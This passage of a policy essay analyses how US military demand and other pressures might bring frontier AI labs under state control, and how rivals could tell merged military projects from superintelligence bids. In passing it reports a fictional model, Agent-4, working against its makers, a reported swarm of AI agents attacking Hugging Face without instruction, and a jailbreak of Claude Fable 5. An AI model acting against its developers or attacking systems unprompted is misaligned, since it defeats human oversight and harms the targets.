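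The president also needs legal authority to seize anything. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman argued that the army could not fight without steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson set out the test that courts now use most. Under it, a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

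Anthropic cited *Youngstown* against Trump's order to federal agencies but lost on that claim because Judge Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A president has far more freedom to decide what federal agencies buy than to seize a private factory.

Few laws would support the seizure of an AI lab. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. The law covers orders for "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that a trained model is one or the other. Officials who wanted to seize a lab would do better to ask Congress for a new law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill already refers to "potential nationalization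 or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review describes this as contingency planning.

### Railways and radio in the First World War

President Wilson seized two whole industries during the First World War, with the clear legal authority that Truman lacked. A 1916 law let him take over transport in wartime. By December 1917 freight cars had jammed the routes to the eastern ports, and the private railways were failing to coordinate. Wilson put the railways under a federal agency led by William McAdoo, the treasury secretary. McAdoo pooled equipment, raised wages and ordered locomotives to standard designs. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their earnings over three earlier years and promised to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty.

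McAdoo wanted to extend federal control for another five years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the railways to their owners on March 1, 1920. Federal control had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

Radio is a closer parallel to AI because it was a new technology with obvious military value. Within days of the American declaration of war in April 1917, Wilson used a 1912 law to put commercial stations under the Navy and shut down amateur ones. The Navy also changed how radio developed. Several companies held patents on different parts of a good radio set, so none could build one without infringing the others'. The Navy promised to cover patent claims against its suppliers, which let manufacturers combine the best designs.

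After the war the Navy asked Congress for a permanent monopoly on radio. Congress refused, and the government returned the commercial stations to their owners on the same day as the railways. Navy officers also urged General Electric not to sell its most powerful transmitter to the British-owned Marconi company. General Electric instead founded the Radio Corporation of America, which bought Marconi's American business, limited foreign shareholding and let a government representative attend board meetings.

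These cases show that the American government can take over an industry and then give it back. In both, Congress had authorised the takeover in advance, the country was in a declared war, and legislators ended government control over the objections of officials who wanted to keep it. Temporarily seizing an AI lab could still do harm. Unlike a railway, a model can be copied, so the government could return the company and keep a copy of its weights. If a takeover came just before a decisive advance, returning the lab two years later might make little difference to foreign rivals.

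### Bills in Congress

Congress has mostly been working on milder measures. In October 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some further conditions. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and training, and report any unauthorised access, sabotage or worrying behaviour by their models. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as the theft of weights, and would have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

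The bill would require labs that sell to the armed forces to let officials see into their development work, which is one way for military demand to extend beyond finished models. It would not let officials decide what a lab trains, and a lab could avoid the requirements by giving up large Pentagon contracts.

The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 deals more with data and property rights. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate versions in July. One provision would change procurement rules to bar companies from using government data to train commercial models. This would reinforce the separation between a lab's public models and any it trained on military data.

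Another clause in the House version could matter more for control of the weights. It would automatically give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" in software supplied under a contract, unless the contractor proved otherwise. These rights normally let the government modify software and share it with other contractors for official work, but not for commercial sale. The Senate version would limit them to noncommercial products. If the House wording became law and courts treated weights as software, the Pentagon might be able to give a lab's model to a competitor to adapt if the lab could not show it had paid for the model itself.

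## Other routes to government control

Officials could use export rules, priority orders or a new statute against a lab that had never sold a model to the armed forces. A government takeover of AI development would not by itself show that military demand was the reason. Officials might act because they think a model's abilities are too dangerous to leave with a company, because a foreign power has stolen a model or sabotaged a lab, or because voters have turned against the labs or want a share of their profits. The labs might also ask for government control themselves.

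Each cause should leave different traces:

| Cause | What sets it off | Who acts first | What officials want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military demand | A supplier limits the use of a model that the armed forces need | The Pentagon | Guaranteed access, unrestricted use, cleared staff |
| Dangerous capability | A test or launch reveals a model that could do serious harm | Cyber, intelligence and trade officials | Early access, tests, a say over release |
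| Foreign theft or sabotage | Spies steal weights or methods, or officials fear that they will | Counter-intelligence agencies | Guards, staff vetting, secure buildings |
| Public anger and money | Job losses, scandals, very large profits | The president and Congress | Shares, taxes, bans |
| Requests from labs | A lab wants rules that bind its competitors too | Congress or the White House | Audits and the power to stop risky work |

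If military demand drives government control, the labs the Pentagon relies on most should lose control to the government first, and officials should take less interest in a lab that is losing its defence business. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to drop Anthropic in February 2026, so the following months were a test of this prediction.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026, soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it refused to sell to the public. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible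 for critical software. The group had about 50 members at first, and on June 2 Anthropic said it would expand it to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

Anthropic made this decision itself. The Cairo Review argues that in doing so, the company conceded the central premise behind state control, which is that some abilities are too important for an ordinary product launch.

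The White House spent the spring arguing over its response. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made government review of new models mandatory. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that officials at one point wanted up to 90 days with each model before release, while the companies asked for 14. Trump abruptly pulled back in May. Politico and other outlets reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called to warn him that the measure would slow the United States in its race with China. On June 2, Trump signed a voluntary version with a 30-day limit.

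*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a process in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after secret tests of the model's cyber abilities and consultation with other officials. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together.

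The order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could automate AI research but was poor at hacking, even though such a model would matter far more to an attempt to build superintelligence.

Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role against companies that quarrel with the administration. Companies with federal contracts may also find that participation is an unofficial requirement, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. If so, procurement would pressure labs to join a scheme that officials designed for a different purpose.

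Geo News attributes the order to concern about what Mythos could do to the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. On that account, dangerous capability is the main cause. But the NSA, whose director sets the threshold, is part of the Pentagon and reportedly already had its own use for Mythos.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received an export control directive from the US government ordering it to shut foreign nationals out of both models, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round the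 model's safeguards.

The directive did not require the worldwide shutdown that followed, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic chose the shutdown to make sure it complied. The company called the affair a misunderstanding, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and DW reports Anthropic's claim that its own tests had found only a small number of already known bugs.

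A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A trade rule could therefore stop a foreign engineer in San Francisco from using a model built by their own employer. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models but left agencies' existing legal powers intact.

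Military dependence is a poor explanation for the directive. It concerned a product for the public, and a civilian department sent it to a company that the Pentagon was trying to remove from its networks. Yet it affected the company's workforce more than the Pentagon's demands in February did.

Hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials more willing to act, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration. Fear of China may also have motivated officials. The Cairo Review considers whether they had secret information that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but doubts that this was the main reason. It cites reports that Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted the government to the jailbreak. A cloud company could therefore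 involve the government in a lab's affairs even if the lab had told officials nothing.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

No publicly known theft of a model has led the US government to take control of a lab, so the argument that theft could cause a takeover rests on forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would soon follow. He predicted that as models improved, officials would eventually realize that superintelligence could decide the military balance and would refuse to leave it to a start-up.

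Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His main practical reason was security. He thought the labs guarded their weights and methods so poorly that China could steal them, and that only a government could vet staff, guard buildings and resist foreign spies at the level required. He also argued that technology with such military power needs a proper chain of command, and that a private chief executive should not control it.

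He did not think this required formal nationalization. The labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with ties like those between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred core researchers might move to a secure site. In this account, the state acts because of what it expects AI to become, and the armed forces' everyday use of current models hardly matters.

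The weakest step in the argument is from government protection of AI labs to government control of them. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations, and federal rules do not require them to build defences against attack by a foreign enemy. The government provides that defence without running the plants. Guarding model weights would be more intrusive, because the thief might be an employee or already have access to the lab's network. Security officials would have to see much of the research, but they could do so without deciding what the lab studies.

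Officials in Washington became alarmed in 2026, roughly when Aschenbrenner predicted, but they responded with a voluntary review and a temporary export restriction. Sacks's call to Trump also suggests a problem with the forecast. An official who fully accepts that AI will decide the contest with China may conclude that the government should leave the labs alone to avoid slowing them down.

### The "AI 2027" scenario

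In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The Chinese government acts first, pooling the country's AI research around DeepCent in mid-2026 because it fears falling behind. Late that year, the Pentagon begins to hire OpenBrain directly for cyber operations, data analysis and research. This ordinary military demand changes very little because procurement is slow.

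In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI capability becomes the main reason to consider government control in early 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional company, shows officials Agent-2, a model that hacks almost as well as the best people and can run in thousands of copies. Somebody suggests nationalizing the company, but the president decides against it and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract.

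In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights of an AI model called Agent-2. The White House responds to the theft through the lab's existing defence contract. It adds military and intelligence staff to the lab's security team, and by May the contract requires clearances for anyone who works on the models. Some foreigners and people who sympathise with AI safety concerns lose their positions.

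In the AI 2027 scenario, public anger matters most in October, when a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers' wishes. The press, Congress and foreign governments react with alarm, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain again to create an oversight committee of officials and company managers. The committee must then choose whether to continue with Agent-4 or slow down. In the ending where it slows down, the president also uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the computing power of other American labs to OpenBrain.

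*AI 2027* is weak evidence about causes because its events are invented, but it is more useful as an illustration of how military demand could contribute to government control without prompting it. In the story, the Pentagon contract has almost no effect until officials have another reason to intervene, and then it becomes their main tool. The officials in the story worry mostly about models that OpenBrain keeps to itself, whereas in 2026 officials actually first intervened over products for outside customers.

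### Public anger and government shares

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case days before. Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters, many of whom feared for their jobs or resented the power of a few technology executives. By July, Sam Altman of OpenAI was proposing that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

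These proposals are about sharing the proceeds of AI. Like the Intel stake, a 5 per cent holding would give officials little control over research, and it could make them less willing to block a profitable model, since the government would lose money too. The holding's political effect might be larger than its legal one, because a lab partly owned by the government would find it harder to tell Congress that its research is a private matter.

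Military dependence has also led the Pentagon to buy shares in a supplier. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which operates the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee buyers for a new factory's magnets for ten years. Missiles and aircraft need such magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. The company kept its managers, however, and the armed forces had few other suppliers. The Pentagon has less reason to buy into a frontier AI lab, because several are competing for its contracts.

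In June a Senate defence panel proposed to limit the Pentagon's direct investments, create an oversight board and require briefings, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

### Requests from the labs

Amodei has asked several times for more government power over AI companies. In June 2026 he argued that Trump's order should have required tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and that he compared it to the regulator that inspects aircraft designs.

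In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic committed to this and asked governments to require it of other AI companies.

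The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, outside auditors and supervision by a board committee. Vice President Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

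On November 30, Amodei published a plan for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The risk assessments would cover training and use inside a lab as well as public releases, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

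Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow a weaker version. It plans to try a 14-day wait, and it moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei supports a law because, he argues, the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary promises.

His plan would give officials a power over training that they did not gain from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the June order or the Fable 5 directive. It would not create a state-run AGI project, because regulators could block work but not direct it. Under pressure, though, officials could use their veto to bargain, for example by hinting that they would approve a lab's next model sooner if the lab also built a military version.

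Critics doubt that the labs should shape these rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly response outside the company. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Sanders to do so, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams). Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. The labs' requests have so far led companies to make promises but have not given the state any new power.

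### Which came first

Military use of frontier models began before all these events, so the dates alone do not show what caused them. The immediate reason for each step and the body that took it are better evidence.

| Event in 2026 | Immediate reason | Who acted | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Anthropic, February and March | Dispute over military use of Claude | Pentagon and president | No control over Anthropic's research or releases |
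| Executive order, June 2 | Mythos's skill at finding software flaws | White House, with the NSA, Treasury and homeland security officials | Early access, if a lab agrees |
| Fable 5 directive, June 12 | Suspected jailbreak | Commerce Department | Temporary say over who could use two models |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, late June | Pressure from the administration, probably over similar risks | Administration | Temporary say over the first customers |
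| Proposals for government shares, June and July | Public hostility and the labs' expected wealth | Trump and Altman | Talks only |
| White House accord, September 29 | AI incidents and calls for common rules | White House and six companies | Voluntary promises |

Military use directly prompted only the exclusion of Anthropic, which left the government with less influence over that lab. Officials gained a say over releases in June because they feared what the models could do. China also has a non-military route to control, since its internet regulator registers AI services before launch.

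The NSA's role in the June order makes the distinction less clear than the table suggests, because the NSA is a Pentagon agency and may get new models weeks before other customers. If military demand is defined broadly, the order was partly a way to get good hacking tools early. But the order also provides for help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which officials would have had reason to worry about even if the NSA had no use for Mythos.

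On the American evidence so far, defence demand therefore gives only weak support to the premise that control over development passes to the state. A lab could turn down every military contract and still have to deal with the government, as Anthropic found in June. In 2026 officials gained some influence over releases but very little over research, so the other causes have not yet established the premise either.

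Military demand could still tighten and prolong government control that began for another reason. A model that finds software flaws threatens American networks but can also be used to attack foreign ones, so the same test result can alarm one government office and attract another. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. If the armed forces come to rely on the model, foreign spies have more reason to steal it and officials have more reason to guard the people who build it. Existing contracts and staff with security clearances would let officials move quickly.

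Reliance would also make it harder to end controls that officials introduced as temporary. An agency that had used a lab's unreleased models for two years would probably object to losing them as strongly as the Navy objected to giving up control of radio.

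## Why a merged project is hard to tell from a superintelligence bid

The fourth premise of the argument is that rivals cannot tell a merged project from a superintelligence bid. In a merged project, a lab develops its models together with the armed forces instead of only selling to them. For example, its engineers have security clearances, it trains models on secret data, or officers help choose what it works on. Foreign governments may learn of such arrangements, but they see very little of how the lab and its government deal with each other.

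### Distinguishability and integration

States had a similar problem with weapons long before AI. A country that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is much milder when the weapons that protect a country are no use for attacking another. A state that builds mostly forts gives its neighbours little cause for alarm, because forts are no use for invading, and the neighbours get some warning if it starts to buy tanks.

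Many weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Outsiders also consider whether something has an innocent use, so a new railway towards a border is more alarming if trade could not cover its cost.

Sorting equipment into offensive and defensive does not get far with AI. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, asks how a state should classify a rival's computing power, and argues that it must first work out whether the purpose is military or civilian. (Hickey wrote the paper at OpenAI.) Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control, call the ease of telling military from civilian uses distinguishability. They judge it by four things:

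- Physical features: a warship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship.
- Development: some military and civilian products come from the same equipment and methods, and others do not.
- Deployment: in the 1970s, civilian space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while nuclear missiles sat in underground silos.
- Speed of conversion: the longer a state needs to turn a civilian asset into a military one, the more time others have to notice.

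They also measure integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Integration matters because of what inspectors might see. A state that lets foreigners check one use of a common technology may reveal secrets about many others. The more a rival needs to inspect, and the more an inspection would expose, the worse the chances of an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, with results that fall into four groups:

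| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: few technical obstacles to a treaty | Warships: treaties with little or no inspection |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production: treaties with intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: no treaty |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because spies could recognise a battleship under construction. It is much harder to tell from outside what a uranium enrichment plant is for, since the same plant can supply power stations or bombs. An American official said in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear facility but could rarely learn what went on inside. States accepted nuclear inspectors partly because a tour of an enrichment plant reveals almost nothing about tanks or aircraft.

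Satellites pose both problems. A net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for capturing a satellite, so a ban on such weapons would need close inspection. But the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting space systems could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information about them, and the superpowers never agreed on a ban.

### Where frontier AI falls

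Vaynman and Volpe put AI and anti-satellite weapons in a group they call the "dead zone". They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden deep in the code. States would refuse to show that code because the same AI would be used in many other weapons and products.

Hickey rates the distinguishability of each part of an AI system: very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, a little higher for software, and high for weapons hardware. A lab can retrain a civilian model for military work with far less data than its original training required, so conversion is cheap and fast. The weights also fit into fairly small files, so transfers are hard to detect.

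Other states also cannot infer a narrow purpose from a general-purpose model's capabilities, as they could with some older systems. Hickey writes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to put the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles of the kind Iran had but would have done little against Russia's, so its limits showed that it was meant to defend against Iran. A frontier model that helps plan air defence can also help plan an attack or write advertising copy.

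These ratings are for AI as a whole, and frontier training alone would rate somewhat better. Millions of people use the finished models, but only a few companies can afford to train them, and they do so in a small number of very large data centres. In that respect, training resembles nuclear fuel production, where outsiders cannot see the purpose but inspectors could check it without learning much about the rest of the armed forces. Labs would still worry about trade secrets. The chemical industry had the same concern when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but it pressed for limits on inspections and did not prevent the treaty.

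A merger takes away this advantage. Inspectors searching a data centre for signs of a superintelligence bid might also find a model trained on secret intelligence reports, or a military command's planning tools. No government would let a rival see those. Merging therefore makes a lab's purpose harder to determine and gives its government a good reason to refuse the inspection that could clear the lab of suspicion.

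### Entanglement

Nuclear strategists have studied what happens when one system serves two military purposes. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examines satellites, radars and communication links that support both nuclear and conventional operations. Suppose the United States, in a conventional war with China, destroys a Chinese satellite that tracks American non-nuclear missiles. If the satellite also watches for nuclear attack, Beijing has lost part of its nuclear warning system and may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such a strike an incidental attack because the damage to nuclear forces is a side effect. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) also include weapons that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead among these dual-purpose systems.

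An asset can become entangled because of a change elsewhere. For example, if the United States deploys long-range conventional gliders, Russian satellites that previously watched only for nuclear missiles will be useful for tracking the gliders, and American commanders will have a new reason to attack the satellites. Similarly, once a military command starts running its planning software in a commercial data centre, an enemy in wartime has an ordinary military reason to attack the building. If the lab also trains its next frontier model there, its government may take the attack as an attempt to hold back the country's AI development permanently.

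The target of sabotage can misread its rival's intentions just as easily. A rival that corrupts a training run because it fears superintelligence might also disable tools that troops need, and the victim could reasonably believe that a war had begun. Acton warns that a state may mistake even cyber espionage against its early-warning systems for a destructive attack. Similarly, a rival that wants to know whether a lab is making a bid has to get into the lab's network, and the lab's security staff cannot easily tell whether an intruder has come to read files or to damage them. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states are supposed to rely on this kind of spying before they decide on anything worse.

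Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, doubt that nuclear entanglement is so dangerous, because states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war by accident. They think such systems may even strengthen deterrence. Their evidence is a good reason not to assume that every ambiguous act leads to escalation. But leaders have far less reason to hesitate before secretly degrading a rival's training run than before risking nuclear war, so the absence of accidental nuclear wars is only weak evidence that states would be as patient with an ambiguous AI project.

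### What a rival has to tell apart

The military-civilian distinction is too coarse for this purpose, because an army can use AI extensively without any ambition to build superintelligence. A rival has to separate three activities:

- Military use: armed forces run a finished model, for instance to summarise drone footage. The model's weights do not change.
- Military improvement: developers train a new model, or retrain an old one, so that it does military work better.
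- A superintelligence bid: a state has a series of models built, each more capable than the last, in order to reach superintelligence before anyone else and keep the advantage.

Military use is the easiest to recognise in principle, because running a model, even heavily, does not by itself produce a better one or bring an army closer to superintelligence.

Improving a model for military use is much harder to separate from a superintelligence bid. For example, a cyber command might ask a lab for an AI agent that can find and exploit flaws in foreign networks. The lab would train it on thousands of software tasks, rewarding it for reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about a flaw, writing a program to test the theory and working for hours without help. The agent would get better at hacking, but also at writing and testing software, which is a large part of AI research. If a researcher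 tried it on the lab's own experiments and found that it saved a week, the whole research department could soon be using it to build the next model. AI would then be speeding up AI research, the process that rivals fear most, even though nobody had ordered a superintelligence bid.

A foreign intelligence service would have had trouble noticing when the work changed, because the lab used the same chips and engineers throughout. The training method that produced the hacking agent was also the one the engineers would have chosen to train an agent to do AI research. The best evidence would have been what the lab did with the hacking agent afterwards, but that happened inside the building, where it was hard for outsiders to see.

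Hegseth's demand for the newest models within 30 days of public release increases the overlap, because much of the military's improvement then comes from each lab's next general model. A lab can therefore serve the Pentagon well just by continuing towards AGI. Hickey gives another reason to expect overlap, which is that military strategy requires long-term planning and an awareness of what other people are doing, and both are valuable in ordinary business software.

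A rival that saw a lab making models for drones would have little reason to suspect a superintelligence bid. A drone needs a small model that responds instantly on a modest chip, and Hickey notes that drones use different models from those of the frontier labs. A bid would be harder to rule out if the lab were improving models for planning, cyber operations, intelligence analysis or weapons research, where the best military model is likely to be the most generally capable one.

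### An example with numbers

A simple calculation shows how a merger changes what a rival can learn. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that 10 per cent of foreign AI projects are superintelligence bids. The rival looks for a single sign, state secrecy, meaning that officials have classified the training work and shut outsiders out. Ordinary trade secrets do not count. A bid shows this sign 90 per cent of the time. When military and commercial work are separate, only 10 per cent of other projects show it. When they are merged, the figure for other projects rises to 60 per cent, because officials want to protect military secrets even if nobody is trying to build superintelligence. For every 1,000 projects, that gives:

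| | Separate work | Merged work |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100 | 100 |
| Bids with secrecy | 90 | 90 |
| Other projects | 900 | 900 |
| Other projects with secrecy | 90 | 540 |
| All projects with secrecy | 180 | 630 |
| Chance that a secret project is a bid | 90 ÷ 180 = 50% | 90 ÷ 630 = about 14% |

When the work is separate, seeing secrecy raises a rival's estimate of the chance of a superintelligence bid from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. When the work is merged, the estimate rises only to about 14 per cent. A merger therefore makes each secret project less suspicious, and it also makes secret projects far more common.

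The rival's next move depends on how it weighs the harm of ignoring a real bid against the harm of attacking an innocent project. If ignoring a real bid would be nine times as bad, the rival should attack whenever the chance of a bid is above 10 per cent, the point at which the two expected losses are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If it would be only one and a half times as bad, the threshold rises to 40 per cent (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1).

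| Rival's rule | Work | Innocent projects attacked, as a share of all projects | Bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act above 10% | Separate | 9% | 10 of 100 |
| Act above 10% | Merged | 54% | 10 of 100 |
| Act above 40% | Separate | 9% | 10 of 100 |
| Act above 40% | Merged | 0% | 100 of 100 |

The nervous rival attacks every secret project with or without a merger, so after a merger it hits six times as many innocent ones. The cautious rival attacks none after a merger, because it considers a 14 per cent chance that a project is a bid too low to act on, so every bid goes ahead.

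The argument that military adoption could set off a clash therefore holds only if the rival would act on a low probability that a project is a superintelligence bid. With these figures, the merger multiplies false alarms only if the rival's threshold for acting is below about 14 per cent. If the threshold is between 14 and 50 per cent, the merger ends both the false alarms and the deterrence. The rival could also have different thresholds for different acts. It might tamper with a training run at 10 per cent but bomb a data centre only at 40 per cent or more. A merger would then lead to more covert sabotage of innocent projects and no bombing, even of real bids.

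Deterrence works by making a bid more dangerous than restraint, and a merger weakens it under both rules. Under the 10 per cent rule, a state that keeps the work separate has a 90 per cent chance of being attacked if it makes a bid and a 10 per cent chance if it holds back. After a merger, the chances are 90 and 60 per cent, so holding back lowers the risk by much less. Under the 40 per cent rule, a merger reduces both chances to zero, so a bid is no more dangerous than restraint.

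The calculation assumes that a merger does not affect how many projects are bids, or how many the rival believes are bids, and the result could change if it does. A foreign government might regard the merger itself as a sign of ambition. If it raised its starting estimate of the chance of a bid from 10 to 40 per cent, it would put the chance at 50 per cent after seeing secrecy, the same as with separate work. The state might also find a bid easier once its officers were inside the lab.

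Rivals can also look for signs other than secrecy. Suppose a second, independent sign, such as a change in hiring, appears in 80 per cent of bids and 10 per cent of other projects. A rival that saw both signs in a merged project would put the chance of a bid at about 57 per cent. The second sign would help a great deal, unless the merger had made it, like secrecy, common among innocent projects.

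A state that wants to hide a bid will also change its behaviour once military and commercial work are merged. It no longer needs to avoid obvious secrecy, because it can classify everything and say that it is protecting military data. Finally, the calculation treats the rival government's decision as a single choice, although that government could wait, spy for longer or ask questions before doing anything irreversible.

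### Whether there was anything to distinguish

This argument assumes that a merger hides a difference outsiders could otherwise see. That assumption is weaker because the leading labs openly pursue AGI, which Barnett and Scher see as a stage on the way to superintelligence. If the labs are already heading for superintelligence, a foreign government does not need to study their secrecy or military contracts to find that out. In the example, the rival would then put the chance of a bid close to 100 per cent before seeing any evidence, and a merger could not raise it much.

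The objection is right about the technology but gives too little weight to the purpose behind it. In a superintelligence bid, a state means to get the technology first and use it to keep others down. A company that wants to build superintelligence and sell access to it could be very dangerous, but it would not necessarily be making such a bid. Three facts about a lab help a rival judge whether the lab is part of one.

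Ownership shows who is likely to benefit. A lab's private shareholders, some of whom may be foreign, would lose money if the government kept the lab's best model for the armed forces. If the government bought them out, or paid them to accept secrecy, it would remove an obstacle to a superintelligence bid, and foreign officials would have good reason to notice.

A lab's customers are probably better evidence of a project's aim. A lab that sells its newest model abroad lets foreigners share the benefits and test what the model can do. Hickey argues that whether an AI system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. A lab that stopped selling its best models and supplied only the government would give up a lot of revenue, and a rival would reasonably ask what the government expected to get in return.

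Secrecy can be evidence of a superintelligence bid as long as it is unusual. A lab has commercial reasons to hide its methods, but it wants customers to know what its products can do. If it hides even the existence of a powerful model, the commercial explanation becomes less convincing. A merger weakens this evidence most, because the merged project can give a respectable military reason for almost any secret.

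These signs describe how a lab behaves now, and its government could change that behavior quickly. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how little foreign customers can rely on continued access, even to a privately owned lab's public products. A cautious rival might reason that Washington could take control of a model shortly before it became decisive, and so give limited weight to private ownership and foreign sales. The signs would still be useful, since a takeover would take time and other governments might see it happening.

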